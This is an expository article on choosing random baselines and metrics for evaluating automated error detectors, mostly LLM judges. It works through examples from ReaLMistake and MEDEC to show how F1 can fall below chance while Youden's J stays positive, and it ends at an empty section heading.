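# Choosing baselines for automated error detectors, and what a score below chance means

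## How an error detector is tested and scored

An automated error detector is a program that reads a piece of work and judges whether, or where, it contains an error. A spell-checker is a simple example. Most of the detectors that researchers now study are large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and follow an instruction written in ordinary language (the prompt). They check work ranging from medical notes to the answers of other language models. They are attractive because they cost less than careful checking by people, which is slow. For one test set of 900 answers, 14 trained annotators needed about 90 hours to mark the errors.

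Researchers test an error detector by running it on work whose errors they already know and counting how often it is right. In several such tests, a detector has scored worse than random guessing. The meaning of such a score depends on the task, the source of the known errors, and the measure used.

### Three examples

ReaLMistake tests how well language models detect errors in 900 answers written by language models. To produce the answers, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, gave two models tasks such as writing a maths problem that meets a list of requirements. Experts marked whether each answer contained an error, and 12 models then tried to reach the same verdicts.

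The second example is a detector that checks clinical notes. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or containing exactly one medical error. In one text, a woman develops sore, stiff hands after a minor respiratory infection and receives methotrexate instead of prednisone, the correct drug. The detector has to identify the error from the note alone.

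Other detectors look for wrong labels in machine learning datasets, which pair items with labels, such as a photograph with the word "tiger". Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten well-known datasets with a method called confident learning. A trained classifier gives each item a probability for every possible label. The method estimates how many labels in the dataset are wrong and flags that many items, starting with those where another label's probability exceeds the given label's by the most. Crowd workers then checked the flagged items and confirmed 51% of them as errors, on average across the datasets.

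### Forms of the task

In the simplest task, flagging, the detector reads one item and answers yes or no. ReaLMistake works this way. Other detectors give each item a score, such as 0 to 10, so users can rank items from most to least suspect. A score becomes a flag when someone sets a threshold. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (Howard, Qi and Silva, 2026) explains that different thresholds produce different verdicts from the same scores.

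A detector may also have to locate the error. Ben Abacha and colleagues ask for the number of the faulty sentence in a note, or −1 if the note is correct, and then for a corrected sentence. Locating an error can be much harder than flagging that a note contains one. Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, was right about whether a note contained an error in 53% of cases and right about the sentence in 24%.

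Finally, a detector can judge two versions of one text, one with the error and one without. This test is easily confused with flagging, but the two can give quite different results. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested language models that check notes drafted by AI scribes, software that turns a recorded consultation into a clinical note. They removed one fact from each of several hundred notes. The best of eight simple designs scored the damaged note below the intact version in 63% of pairs (counting a tie as half), where chance would give 50%. When the same design judged single notes against a fixed threshold, it flagged 8.3% of the damaged notes and 6.5% of the intact ones, a difference that could be noise. A hospital would have no intact version to compare with, so Fox and colleagues treat the 63% as a ceiling on capability and the two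 flagging rates as the measure of how the detector would perform in use.

### Where the right answers come from

Reference labels are the verdicts that researchers score a detector against. In ReaLMistake, one expert marked each answer and another verified the marking. In MEDEC, the labels come from how the notes were made, because the annotators inserted the errors themselves.

Reference labels can be wrong, sometimes badly. A common way to test AI scribes is to compare their notes with notes written by clinicians. Fox and colleagues audited 98 of these clinician-written notes against transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. They built their own list of facts from the transcripts instead. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that their corrected labels were not always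 right either, even where all five reviewers agreed on a correction.

The errors are either natural or planted. A natural error arose in the ordinary course of the work, like the mistakes in ReaLMistake. A planted error is one that someone deliberately added to correct work. For example, four medical students changed 244 real hospital notes for MEDEC by replacing a medical term with a similar but wrong one.

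Kamoi and colleagues hold that artificial mistakes cannot test error detection in realistic settings. The objection has some merit, because the students had to choose errors that contradicted at least two other parts of the note. This guarantees that a reader can find the errors, which is not guaranteed for real mistakes. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) draws the same contrast for dataset labels, between planted noise, which usually flips labels at random, and the systematic noise that comes from annotators with little expertise or from automatic labelling rules. Planting errors is also difficult. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most failures occurred because the fact remained somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally. The thresholds they had set on planted omissions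 also did not carry over to real notes from commercial scribes.

But nobody has a complete list of natural errors. Northcutt and colleagues sent only flagged items to human reviewers, so their 51% doesn't measure how many wrong labels the method missed. The figure also varies widely between datasets. Reviewers confirmed 15 of 100 flags on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 275 of 307 on AudioSet, a collection of sounds. *Wake Vision* (2024) reports that 12 to 16% of flags were real errors with the same method on a large set of images. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, could count missed errors because they used MEDEC, where every error is on record. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, reports that 81% of flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with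 3% of unflagged ones.

Some studies use both planted and natural errors. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From zero-shot to fine-tuning*, took 1,500 correct ultrasound reports, planted one or two errors in 70% of them, and added 300 reports with natural errors. Researchers who plant errors choose how common they are, and several of the measures below depend heavily on that rate.

### A test of 100 answers

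Suppose a detector reads 100 answers, of which 60 are wrong according to the reference labels. It flags 30 answers, and 24 of those are wrong. All the common measures for yes/no verdicts are calculated from four counts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

An error counts as the positive case throughout, so a flag on a wrong answer is a success.

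| Measure | Meaning | In this test |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (p) | share of items that contain an error | 60/100 = 0.60 |
| Flag rate (q) | share of items that the detector flags | 30/100 = 0.30 |
| Recall (sensitivity) | share of erroneous items that it flags | 24/60 = 0.40 |
| False-positive rate | share of correct items that it flags | 6/40 = 0.15 |
| Precision | share of flagged items that contain an error | 24/30 = 0.80 |
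| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.80 × 0.40 / (0.80 + 0.40) = 0.53 |
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | (24 + 34)/100 = 0.58 |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of recall and (1 − false-positive rate) | (0.40 + 0.85)/2 = 0.625 |
| Discrimination (J) | recall minus false-positive rate | 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 |

J also goes by the name of Youden index. Balanced accuracy carries the same information on another scale, since it equals (1 + J)/2.

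The detector misses most of the wrong answers, but its flags are usually right, and it flags a much larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones. This performance looks better on some single-number scores than on others. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two, so the low recall pulls it down to 0.53 despite the high precision. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, warn against F1 for other reasons. Its formula ignores the 34 correct answers that the detector rightly left unflagged, and its value depends on which class counts as positive. Swapping the classes here would raise F1 from 0.53 to 0.62 without changing any of the detector's verdicts.

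Prevalence matters just as much. If the same detector, with the same recall and false-positive rate, reads 1,000 answers of which only 100 are wrong, it flags 40 wrong answers and 135 correct ones. Precision falls from 0.80 to 0.23 and F1 from 0.53 to 0.29, while accuracy rises from 0.58 to 0.81 and J remains 0.25. Of the summary measures in the table, only J and balanced accuracy stay the same when the proportion of wrong answers changes but the detector's recall and false-positive rate do not.

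### Scoring a ranking

For detectors that give scores, the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. As Van Calster and colleagues also explain, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen erroneous item has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half.

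AUROC compares every wrong answer with every correct one, giving 1 point when the wrong answer has the higher error score and half a point for a tie. For example, if three wrong answers have error scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three correct answers have 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, there are nine pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three correct ones (3 points). The one at 0.6 scores higher than two of them (2 points). The one at 0.3 scores higher than the correct answer at 0.1 and ties with the one at 0.3 (1.5 points). The total is 6.5 points out of 9, an AUROC of 0.72. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means that correct answers tend to get higher error scores than wrong ones.

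The same six items show how much a threshold can do to a score.

| Threshold | Items flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | J | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

F1 rises by half from the first row to the last, although the scores and J are identical. Only the number of items the detector flags changes.

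The pair count also works for yes/no verdicts if a flag scores 1 and no flag scores 0. The test of 100 answers has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. The detector flagged the wrong answer and passed the correct one in 24 × 34 = 816 of them, did the reverse in 36 × 6 = 216, and tied on the remaining 1,368. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (816 + 684)/2,400 = 0.625, which equals the balanced accuracy. A detector with a single threshold therefore has J above zero if and only if this AUROC is above 0.5.

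### What a baseline is for

An accuracy score is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the test items contain errors. Myles and colleagues raised the accuracy of GPT-5 on MEDEC from 0.669 to 0.785 by optimising the prompt. About half of MEDEC's test notes contain an error, so a program that flags every note would be right about half the time. In the batch of 1,000 answers above, a program that never flags anything would reach 0.90, so a detector with an accuracy of 0.81 would do worse than that program, even though 0.81 is higher than 0.785.

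A baseline is the score of a method that lacks the ability being tested. The simplest such method is a guesser, a detector whose verdict does not depend on the item. Guessers can have different flag rates. A prevalence-rate guesser, which papers often list as "random" in their tables, flags at a rate equal to the prevalence. A same-rate guesser flags as often as the detector under test. At the limit, an always-flag detector flags every item. On some measures, the choice of flag rate changes the baseline greatly.

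A prevalence-rate guesser would flag about 60 of the 100 answers, and about 60% of its flags would be right, so its F1 would be near 0.60. The invented detector scored 0.53, which is worse than random on this comparison. But it flags 40% of wrong answers and only 15% of correct ones, while any guesser would be expected to flag both kinds at the same rate.

Kamoi and colleagues found that detectors built on language models, including strong ones, often had lower F1 scores than the random baseline. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) report that 13 of 15 models did worse than random at getting both notes of a pair right, although their F1 scores would normally be considered moderate.

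"Below random" can thus mean different things. A detector can score lower than the random baseline a paper prints, on that paper's measure. It can also discriminate worse than chance, with J below zero or AUROC below 0.5 by more than sampling noise explains, which means it treats correct work as more suspect than faulty work. Noise alone will also occasionally push a score below chance. In tests by Ben Abacha and colleagues, ChatGPT gave the right yes/no verdict on 48.1% of MEDEC's 925 test notes, and tossing a fair coin for each note would do that badly or worse about one time in eight.

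## What guessing scores under each measure

The chance level of a measure is the score a guesser would average over many runs. It is the same for every guesser on some measures, but on others, including F1, it depends on how often the guesser flags items and how many items contain errors. This applies to detectors that flag or rank whole items. Guessing succeeds less often when a detector has to judge both texts of a pair correctly or identify the faulty sentence.

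### F1

Suppose a share p of the items contain errors, and a guesser flags each item with probability q. On average it flags a share q of the erroneous items, so its recall is q. It also flags a share q of the correct items, so its false-positive rate is q too. The flagged items are a random sample of the whole set, so a share p of them contain errors, and its precision is p. Its F1 is therefore

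F1 = 2pq / (p + q).

A detector that guesses at the prevalence rate has q = p, so its F1 is p. One that flags everything has q = 1, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p).

| Guesser | F1 at p = 0.05 | F1 at p = 0.5 | F1 at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 10% of items | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Flags half of the items | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Prevalence-rate guesser | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Always-flag detector | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

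In the last column, F1 ranges from 0.18 to 0.89 among detectors that ignore the items. Guessing can also produce high F1 scores on real test sets. Flagging every note in MEDEC, where about half contain an error, would give an F1 near 0.67. Flagging every report in Lai and colleagues' ultrasound set, where 70% have planted errors, would give 0.82.

A guesser can raise its expected F1 by flagging more items. Its expected precision stays at the prevalence, p, while its expected recall grows with each flag. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that a classifier with no information maximises its expected F1 by flagging everything, whatever the prevalence. They fix the number of errors, a, and the number of flags, c. The denominator of F1 is then a + c, and the expected number of correctly flagged errors is cp. Expected F1 is therefore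 2cp/(a + c), which increases with c.

This is the formula above written in counts, and it is exact when the guesser flags a fixed number of items. If the guesser decides item by item, the number of flags varies and the average F1 is slightly lower. For a prevalence-rate guesser on the test with 60 wrong answers out of 100, the average is 0.599 instead of 0.600.

Lipton and colleagues also derive the best threshold for a detector whose scores are calibrated probabilities, so that, for example, 30% of items scored 0.3 contain errors. To maximise F1, the detector should flag every item whose probability of error is at least half the best F1 it can reach. An uninformative detector gives every item the probability p. Half of its best F1 is p/(1 + p), which is less than p, so it should flag every item.

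### Other measures of flagging

Two other measures often appear alongside those in the test of 100 answers. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the Pearson correlation between verdicts and reference labels, with both coded as 0 or 1. Cohen's kappa subtracts a same-rate guesser's accuracy from the detector's accuracy, then divides by the largest value this difference could take, so that a perfect detector scores 1.

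The table below gives the chance level of each measure and its value for that test, where p = 0.60. The detector flagged 30 answers, so its same-rate guesser has q = 0.30.

| Measure | Guesser with flag rate q | Same-rate guesser | Prevalence-rate guesser | Always-flag detector | The detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | q | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Precision | p | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
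| F1 | 2pq/(p + q) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy | pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| J | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| MCC | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.27 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |

The detector beats some guessers and loses to others on recall, F1 and accuracy. On the other measures, it beats every guesser for which the measure is defined.

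The formula for accuracy has two parts because a guesser can be right in two ways, by flagging an error or by passing a correct item. When 5% of items contain errors, never flagging gives an accuracy of 0.95, randomly flagging at the prevalence rate gives 0.905, and always flagging gives 0.05. When half of the items contain errors, every guesser gets 0.5, which is why a coin was a reasonable comparison for ChatGPT's 48.1% on MEDEC.

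For any guesser, recall and the false-positive rate both equal q, so J is zero and balanced accuracy is 0.5. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (Li, 2024) rewrites the formula for MCC in terms of prevalence, recall and specificity. The numerator is then recall plus specificity minus one, which is J, so the two measures always have the same sign. When they are not zero, MCC also depends on prevalence. On the batch of 1,000 answers with only 100 wrong, the same detector's MCC would fall from 0.27 to 0.20.

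Li also shows that the choice of guesser can matter a lot. In a test of predicting which people arrested in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend, a prevalence-rate guesser scored below five trained models on every measure, including recall, whereas a guesser that flagged everyone would have had perfect recall.

### Measures of ranking

A guesser can also give items random scores. In any pair of one erroneous and one correct item, each is then equally likely to score higher, so AUROC is 0.5 on average. A guesser that gives every item the same score ties on every pair and also gets 0.5. Prevalence doesn't affect either result, because every pair contains one item of each kind.

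Random scores give an area under the precision-recall curve of about p, the share of items that contain errors. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. When scores are random, the items above any threshold are a random sample, so precision stays near p at every level of recall. An area of 0.5 is therefore ten times the chance level when 5% of items contain errors, but well below it when 80% do. In small tests, the chance level is slightly higher than p if researchers calculate the area as average precision, the mean of the precision values at each erroneous item in the ranking. With 60 errors among 100 items, the expected score for a random ranking is 0.617.

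A fixed chance level makes results easier to compare across test sets. Li simulated 156 data sets that differed in prevalence but had the same sample size and relationships between variables, and used them to compare 18 measures. AUROC varied least, both in the values it gave each model and in how it ranked them. Critics consider this insensitivity to prevalence a weakness, since a detector for rare errors can have a good AUROC while most of its flags are false alarms. Average precision would reveal that problem, but readers need to know the prevalence to interpret it.

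### Comparing detectors at the same flag rate

In the F1 row of the table above, the detector scores below the prevalence-rate guesser and above the same-rate guesser. Only the second comparison tests whether the detector can tell errors from correct work. A detector beats a guesser with the same flag rate on F1 exactly when its precision exceeds p, which happens exactly when J is above zero. This assumes that the test contains both errors and correct work, and that the detector flags at least one item.

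First, write F1 as twice the number of correctly flagged errors, divided by the number of errors plus the number of flags. As shares of all items, the errors are p, the flags are q, and the correctly flagged errors are precision × q. So

F1 of the detector = 2 × precision × q / (p + q).

The same-rate guesser has the same p and q as the detector, and its precision is p. Dividing the detector's F1 by the guesser's gives the detector's precision divided by p, so the detector has the higher F1 if and only if its precision is above p. In the test of 100 answers, this ratio is 0.80/0.60, or 1.33, which matches the F1 scores of 0.53 for the detector and 0.40 for the guesser.

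The second step connects precision to J. Correctly flagged errors are also a share p × recall of all items, so precision = p × recall / q. It exceeds p exactly when recall exceeds q. But the flag rate is itself a weighted average of the two rates at which the detector flags:

q = p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate.

Recall is larger than this average exactly when it is larger than the false-positive rate, that is, when J is positive. Combining the two steps also gives the difference in F1, which is 2p(1 − p)J/(p + q).

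When the flag rates differ, whether an F1 is above or below the random row does not determine the sign of J. For example, a second detector might flag 53 of the 60 wrong answers and 37 of the 40 correct ones, or 90 of the 100 in total. Its F1 would be 0.71, above the prevalence-rate guesser's 0.60, but its J would be −0.04 because it flags 88% of wrong answers and 93% of correct ones. A guesser that also flagged 90 answers would have an F1 of 0.72.

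### The Dutch Draw

Reporting a random baseline for F1 or accuracy requires choosing its flag rate. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) proposes using the guesser with the best expected score on the measure in question.

The Dutch Draw baseline is based on guessers that flag a fixed number of items at random. The number of errors among the flagged items follows the hypergeometric distribution, like the number of red balls in a handful taken from an urn. When the number of flags is fixed, most measures are linear in the number of errors flagged, so the expected score is a simple function of the flag rate. The baseline is the highest expected score at any flag rate, or the lowest for measures where lower scores are better.

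van de Bijl and colleagues require a universal baseline to be general, simple and informative. General means that it applies to any yes/no classification problem, without retraining. A simple baseline is quick to compute and easy to explain. An informative one supports a clear conclusion when a method scores above or below it, and here they use the example of a high jump. A bar that anyone can clear, or that nobody can, doesn't distinguish a professional from an amateur.

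For most measures, the best guesser is trivial. On accuracy, it flags everything if more than half of the items contain errors, and nothing if fewer do. On F1, it flags everything. On J, balanced accuracy, kappa and MCC, every flag rate for which the measure is defined does equally well. If a measure is undefined when a detector flags nothing or everything, the best guesser may have to treat one item differently from the rest. The geometric mean of recall and specificity is an exception. With ten items, nine of which contain errors, the best guesser flags three. Comparing a detector with the best guesser is least useful on recall, because flagging everything already earns a perfect score. Van de Bijl and colleagues conclude that such measures are poor indicators of overall performance.

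Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* that no way of guessing has a higher expected score than flagging the best fixed number of items, provided that the measure does not depend on the order of the items and that the order is random. Without a random order, a guesser that always outputs one particular list of verdicts would be perfect on any test whose labels happened to match that list. With a random order, only the number of flags affects the expected score. Any guesser's expected score is then an average of the expected scores for different numbers of flags, and an average cannot exceed the highest of them.

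Pries and colleagues consider two possible unfair advantages of the baseline. It can flag exactly k items across the whole test, while an ordinary detector judges one item at a time. For accuracy, setting the baseline also requires knowing whether errors make up at least half of the items. Pries and colleagues reply that any detector that actually uses the items should still beat the baseline. That is reasonable for accuracy, J and MCC, where an informative detector can always be set to do at least as well as a guesser. But a detector whose flag rate is already fixed may not beat the baseline on F1 or accuracy.

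Van de Bijl and colleagues trained five standard algorithms with default settings to predict heart disease in a set of 303 patients, 139 of whom had it. Always predicting disease gives a baseline F1 of 0.629. Two algorithms, a decision tree and k-nearest neighbours, scored below this, which the researchers treat as a reason to reconsider them. The test set was a random tenth of the data, about 30 patients, so a few different predictions could have changed the result. More importantly, an algorithm with a low F1 can still have a positive J, so the comparison alone cannot show that the two had learned nothing.

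Their proposal for rescaling scores has the same limitation. It sets a perfect score to 1, the best guesser's score to 0, and the worst guesser's score to −1. On this scale, the detector in the test of 100 answers has an F1 of −0.30, although its J is positive.

### Whether always-flag is a fair rival

An obvious objection to this baseline is that a useful detector shouldn't have to beat one that nobody would use. A hospital that installed a detector that flags everything would still have to check every note, and Lipton and colleagues call flagging everything undesirable when positive cases are rare.

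An always-flag detector isn't useful in practice, but including it as a baseline helps readers interpret other detectors' scores. If flagging everything earns an F1 of 0.89, then an F1 of 0.85 on the same test is not by itself evidence of skill. Removing the always-flag detector from the table would not make a high F1 any harder to get without reading the items. Van de Bijl and colleagues similarly argue that a baseline is a minimum requirement, not a candidate for the best method.

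A detector tuned to maximise F1 will move towards flagging everything wherever it has no information. Lipton and colleagues found this when they assigned subject headings from a vocabulary of 26,853 terms to biomedical articles, choosing thresholds to maximise the average F1 across terms. Several very rare terms, including "Platypus", then appeared on more than a third of the test documents. With a single rare label, the resulting F1 would be so low that nobody would use the system. In an error-detection test where most items contain errors, F1 would be high, and nobody could detect the problem from the score alone.

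The comparison is much less informative when a detector scores below the baseline. Suppose a detector flags 30 of the 100 answers and every flag is correct. Its F1 is 0.67, still below the 0.75 for flagging everything. Even with no false flags, it would need to flag more than 36 answers to beat that score. Yet the detector has skill, and a person who needed reliable warnings might well prefer it to one that flags more.

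Beating the always-flag detector on F1, by contrast, is good evidence that a detector does better than chance. A detector with J at or below zero cannot have a higher F1 than a guesser that flags at the same rate, and that guesser cannot beat the always-flag detector. So an F1 above 2p/(1 + p) implies a positive J on that test set. If the detector's true J is zero or negative, the result must be due to sampling noise. Lipton and colleagues suggest adjusting what counts as a good score when a trivial system gets 0.9, and 2p/(1 + p) is the natural baseline for that adjustment.

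### Chance correction

Researchers can avoid much of this by choosing a measure on which no guesser does well. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, calls this property chance correction. A measure has it if the highest expected score for any random classifier is well below 1 and depends only on the number of classes, not on their prevalence. The correction is strict if all random classifiers have the same expected score for a given number of classes, and complete if that score also stays the same as the number of classes changes.

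Error flagging has two classes, "error" and "correct", and several of the measures that Opitz examines average over them. Macro precision is the mean of the two classes' precisions. Macro recall is the mean of their recalls, which is the same as balanced accuracy. Macro F1 is usually the mean of their F1 scores, while weighted F1 weights each score by the size of its class.

| Measure | Chance correction | Score of a guesser with two classes |
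|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, weighted F1 | none | depends on prevalence and flag rate |
| Macro F1 | yes, but not strict | at most 0.5 |
| Balanced accuracy, macro precision | strict | 0.5 |
| Kappa, MCC | complete | 0 |

Opitz does not analyse F1 with errors as the only positive class, but it fails the definition. Its best guesser scores 2p/(1 + p), which approaches 1 as p, the share of answers with errors, rises. Averaging F1 over both classes removes this advantage. In the test of 100 answers, the always-flag guesser has an F1 of 0.75 for errors and 0 for correct answers, so its macro F1 is 0.375. The best guesser on macro F1 is the prevalence-rate guesser, with 0.5. The detector scores higher than every guesser, with 0.53 for errors and 0.62 for correct answers, a macro F1 of 0.58.

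You can't always tell a measure's chance level from its name. Opitz notes that some papers use "macro F1" for the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall. That measure is strictly chance-corrected, unlike the more common macro F1, and the two can differ by as much as 0.5 on the same verdicts. Among 42 papers describing classification contests in SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, only 23.8% gave a formula for their measure.

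Chance correction also has drawbacks. Extra mistakes can raise kappa and MCC scores. Opitz also warns that the strict and complete forms can give less weight to how many verdicts were right in the given data set, and declines to recommend one measure for every purpose.

There is a stronger argument for J when researchers use a language model as a judge to estimate how often other models make errors, and then compare those models, as they often do. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that J, or equivalently balanced accuracy, is the right measure for choosing the judge. This is because the flag rate can be written as q = false-positive rate + pJ, so if the judge has the same recall and false-positive rate on two models, the difference between their flag rates is J times the true difference in their error rates. A judge with the recall of 0.40 and false-positive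 rate of 0.15 from the test of 100 answers would flag 30% of the answers from a model that is wrong 60% of the time, and 25% from a model that is wrong 40% of the time, which shrinks a gap of 20 percentage points to 5. A judge with a J of zero would flag both models equally often, and one with a negative J would put them in the wrong order.

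## Scores below random that reflect how often a detector flags

An F1 score below the random baseline can mean that a detector flags the wrong items, or only that it flags few items. ReaLMistake and a study of paired clinical notes report figures detailed enough to distinguish the two.

### GPT-4 on ReaLMistake

GPT-4 wrote 420 of the 900 answers in ReaLMistake, and Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote the other 480. The models had to invent maths problems, check every part of a Wikipedia sentence against given evidence, and answer factual questions, or reject a question as unanswerable if it contained a false detail. Kamoi and colleagues chose tasks on which GPT-4 would often fail, so about 62% of GPT-4's answers and about 81% of Llama 2's contain an error.

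They gave every answer to 12 models with four prompts and published each model's average F1 over the prompts for each of three tasks and two sources of answers, which makes 72 scores. Their random baseline flags answers at random at the same rate as answers are wrong, so its F1 equals the share of wrong answers. Of the 72 scores, 61 are below this baseline.

One of the lowest scores came from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 when it checked its own fact-verification answers. Its F1 was 0.127, against 0.629 for the guesser. Its precision was 100%, but its recall was 6.8%. Since 88 of the 140 answers were wrong, it flagged about six wrong answers per prompt and no correct ones.

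GPT-4 flagged only six of 140 answers, a rate of 4.3%. A guesser that flags at the same rate has an expected F1 of 0.08, and GPT-4's score is more than 50% higher. That could be luck, since six random flags would all land on wrong answers about one time in 17. But nothing here suggests that GPT-4 mistook correct answers for wrong ones, and its score is low because it flagged so few answers.

Accuracy also makes GPT-4 look worse than the guesser, for the same reason. GPT-4 was right in 41.4% of its verdicts, while the guesser would be right in 53.3%. A detector that never flagged anything would be right in 37.1%. When most items contain errors, a detector that rarely flags will have low accuracy even if all its flags are correct.

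The random row is hard to match on this test. A detector with no false flags has an F1 of 2 × recall / (1 + recall), so it matches the prevalence-rate guesser only when its recall reaches p/(2 − p), where p is the share of responses that contain errors. Such a detector would have to catch 46% of the errors in GPT-4's fact-verification answers, and two thirds of those in Llama 2's maths problems, 80% of which contain errors.

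The random baseline would be much lower if errors were rarer. Suppose GPT-4 checked a set in which 10% of the answers were wrong, again catching 6.8% of them with no false flags. Its F1 would still be 0.127, because F1 depends only on recall when precision is perfect. The random baseline would fall to 0.10, so the same detector would score above it.

### Recovering J from published averages

Kamoi and colleagues do not report false-positive rates, but precision seems to be a usable substitute, because J is negative whenever precision is below prevalence. GPT-3.5 Turbo had an average precision of 49.9% on the same 140 answers, well below the prevalence of 62.9%, so it seems to flag correct answers at a higher rate than incorrect ones.

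That conclusion doesn't follow, because the 49.9% is an average over four prompts, and a prompt that produces few flags counts as much as one that produces many. Suppose a model flags 40 answers under one prompt and is right about 28 of them, then flags one answer under another prompt and is wrong. Its average precision is 35%, although 28 of its 41 flags were right.

Recall and accuracy do not have this problem, since each prompt's figure has the same denominator. Their averages can be combined to give the average false-positive rate:

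false-positive rate = 1 − (accuracy − p × recall) / (1 − p).

GPT-3.5 had an accuracy of 48.2% and a recall of 36.9%, so its false-positive rate was about 33% and its J about 0.04, slightly above zero. However, some models gave no clear verdict on some answers, and Kamoi and colleagues classed those replies as invalid. If the accuracy figures count invalid replies as mistakes, the formula overstates the false-positive rate, and the true J is higher than calculated.

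Here are several detectors on GPT-4's fact-verification answers, in order of F1. The false-positive rates and J values come from this calculation.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | J | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-flag detector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.83 | 0.84 | −0.01 | 0.70 |
| Prevalence-rate guesser | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.45 | 0.63 | −0.18 | 0.51 |
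| Claude 3 Opus | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 version | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The detectors rank in the same order by F1 as by recall, but in a different order by J. Llama 2 70B has an F1 well above the random row, but it flags correct answers as often as wrong ones. Guessing at random with the same flag rate, about 84%, would have given an F1 of 0.72. Claude 3 Opus has an F1 below the random row, yet it separates wrong answers from correct ones better than any other detector in the table.

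Mistral 7B, a small open model, is the only detector here that may really have judged the answers the wrong way round. Its average precision of 58.4% is also below prevalence, and its J is negative whether calculated from accuracy or from precision (−0.09 from precision). With only 52 correct answers in the set, this could still be noise.

### Strong models that flag too little

The same calculation for Claude 3 Opus and the two versions of GPT-4 on all six sets gives 18 values of J, all positive, ranging from 0.07 to 0.73. In 13 of these cases, the model's F1 is still below the one in the random row, because the model flagged so few answers.

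The always-flag detector is harder still to beat, with an F1 of 0.77 on GPT-4's answers and between 0.89 and 0.90 on Llama 2's. Only one of the 72 scores exceeds it, the 0.908 that the January 2024 version of GPT-4 reached on Llama 2's maths problems. The June 2023 version scored 0.887 on the same set, just below the always-flag detector's 0.889. It flagged 81% of the flawed problems and only about 8% of the sound ones, which gives a J of 0.73. These comparisons also use averages over the four prompts.

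On two of the three tasks, the more capable models flagged fewer answers and had lower F1 scores than weaker ones. Kamoi and colleagues compared each detector's results with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two chatbots. On GPT-4's fact-verification answers, models with higher ratings had higher precision (a rank correlation of 0.78) and lower recall (−0.77). The pattern was similar on the answerability questions. On the maths problems, precision rose with the rating but recall hardly changed. Llama 2 13B, a smaller version of Llama 2 70B, had an F1 of 0.654 on the fact-verification answers, while GPT-4 had 0.127.

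In their summary, Kamoi and colleagues describe the strong models as conservative about detecting mistakes and note that they miss many errors. This is a serious fault, since anyone who used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to catch errors in those fact checks would have missed 93% of them. Lowering the threshold may be enough to fix a detector that flags too little, but no threshold would help one that cannot recognise an error.

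A detector may also correctly flag an answer for a bad reason. One of the test answers concerns a claim that the rugby player Mick Adams was born in Widnes and died in Australia. The evidence supports neither detail, but the answer accepted the birthplace and called the whole claim unclear. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus both correctly flagged this answer but repeated its mistake about the birthplace. Kamoi and colleagues read samples of the explanations and found that open models' explanations were often wrong even when the verdict was right. Such verdicts still receive full credit under both J and F1.

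Kamoi and colleagues collected the detectors' verdicts in February and March 2024. There appear to be no published results on ReaLMistake for models released in 2025 or 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would do.

### Testing detectors on pairs of notes

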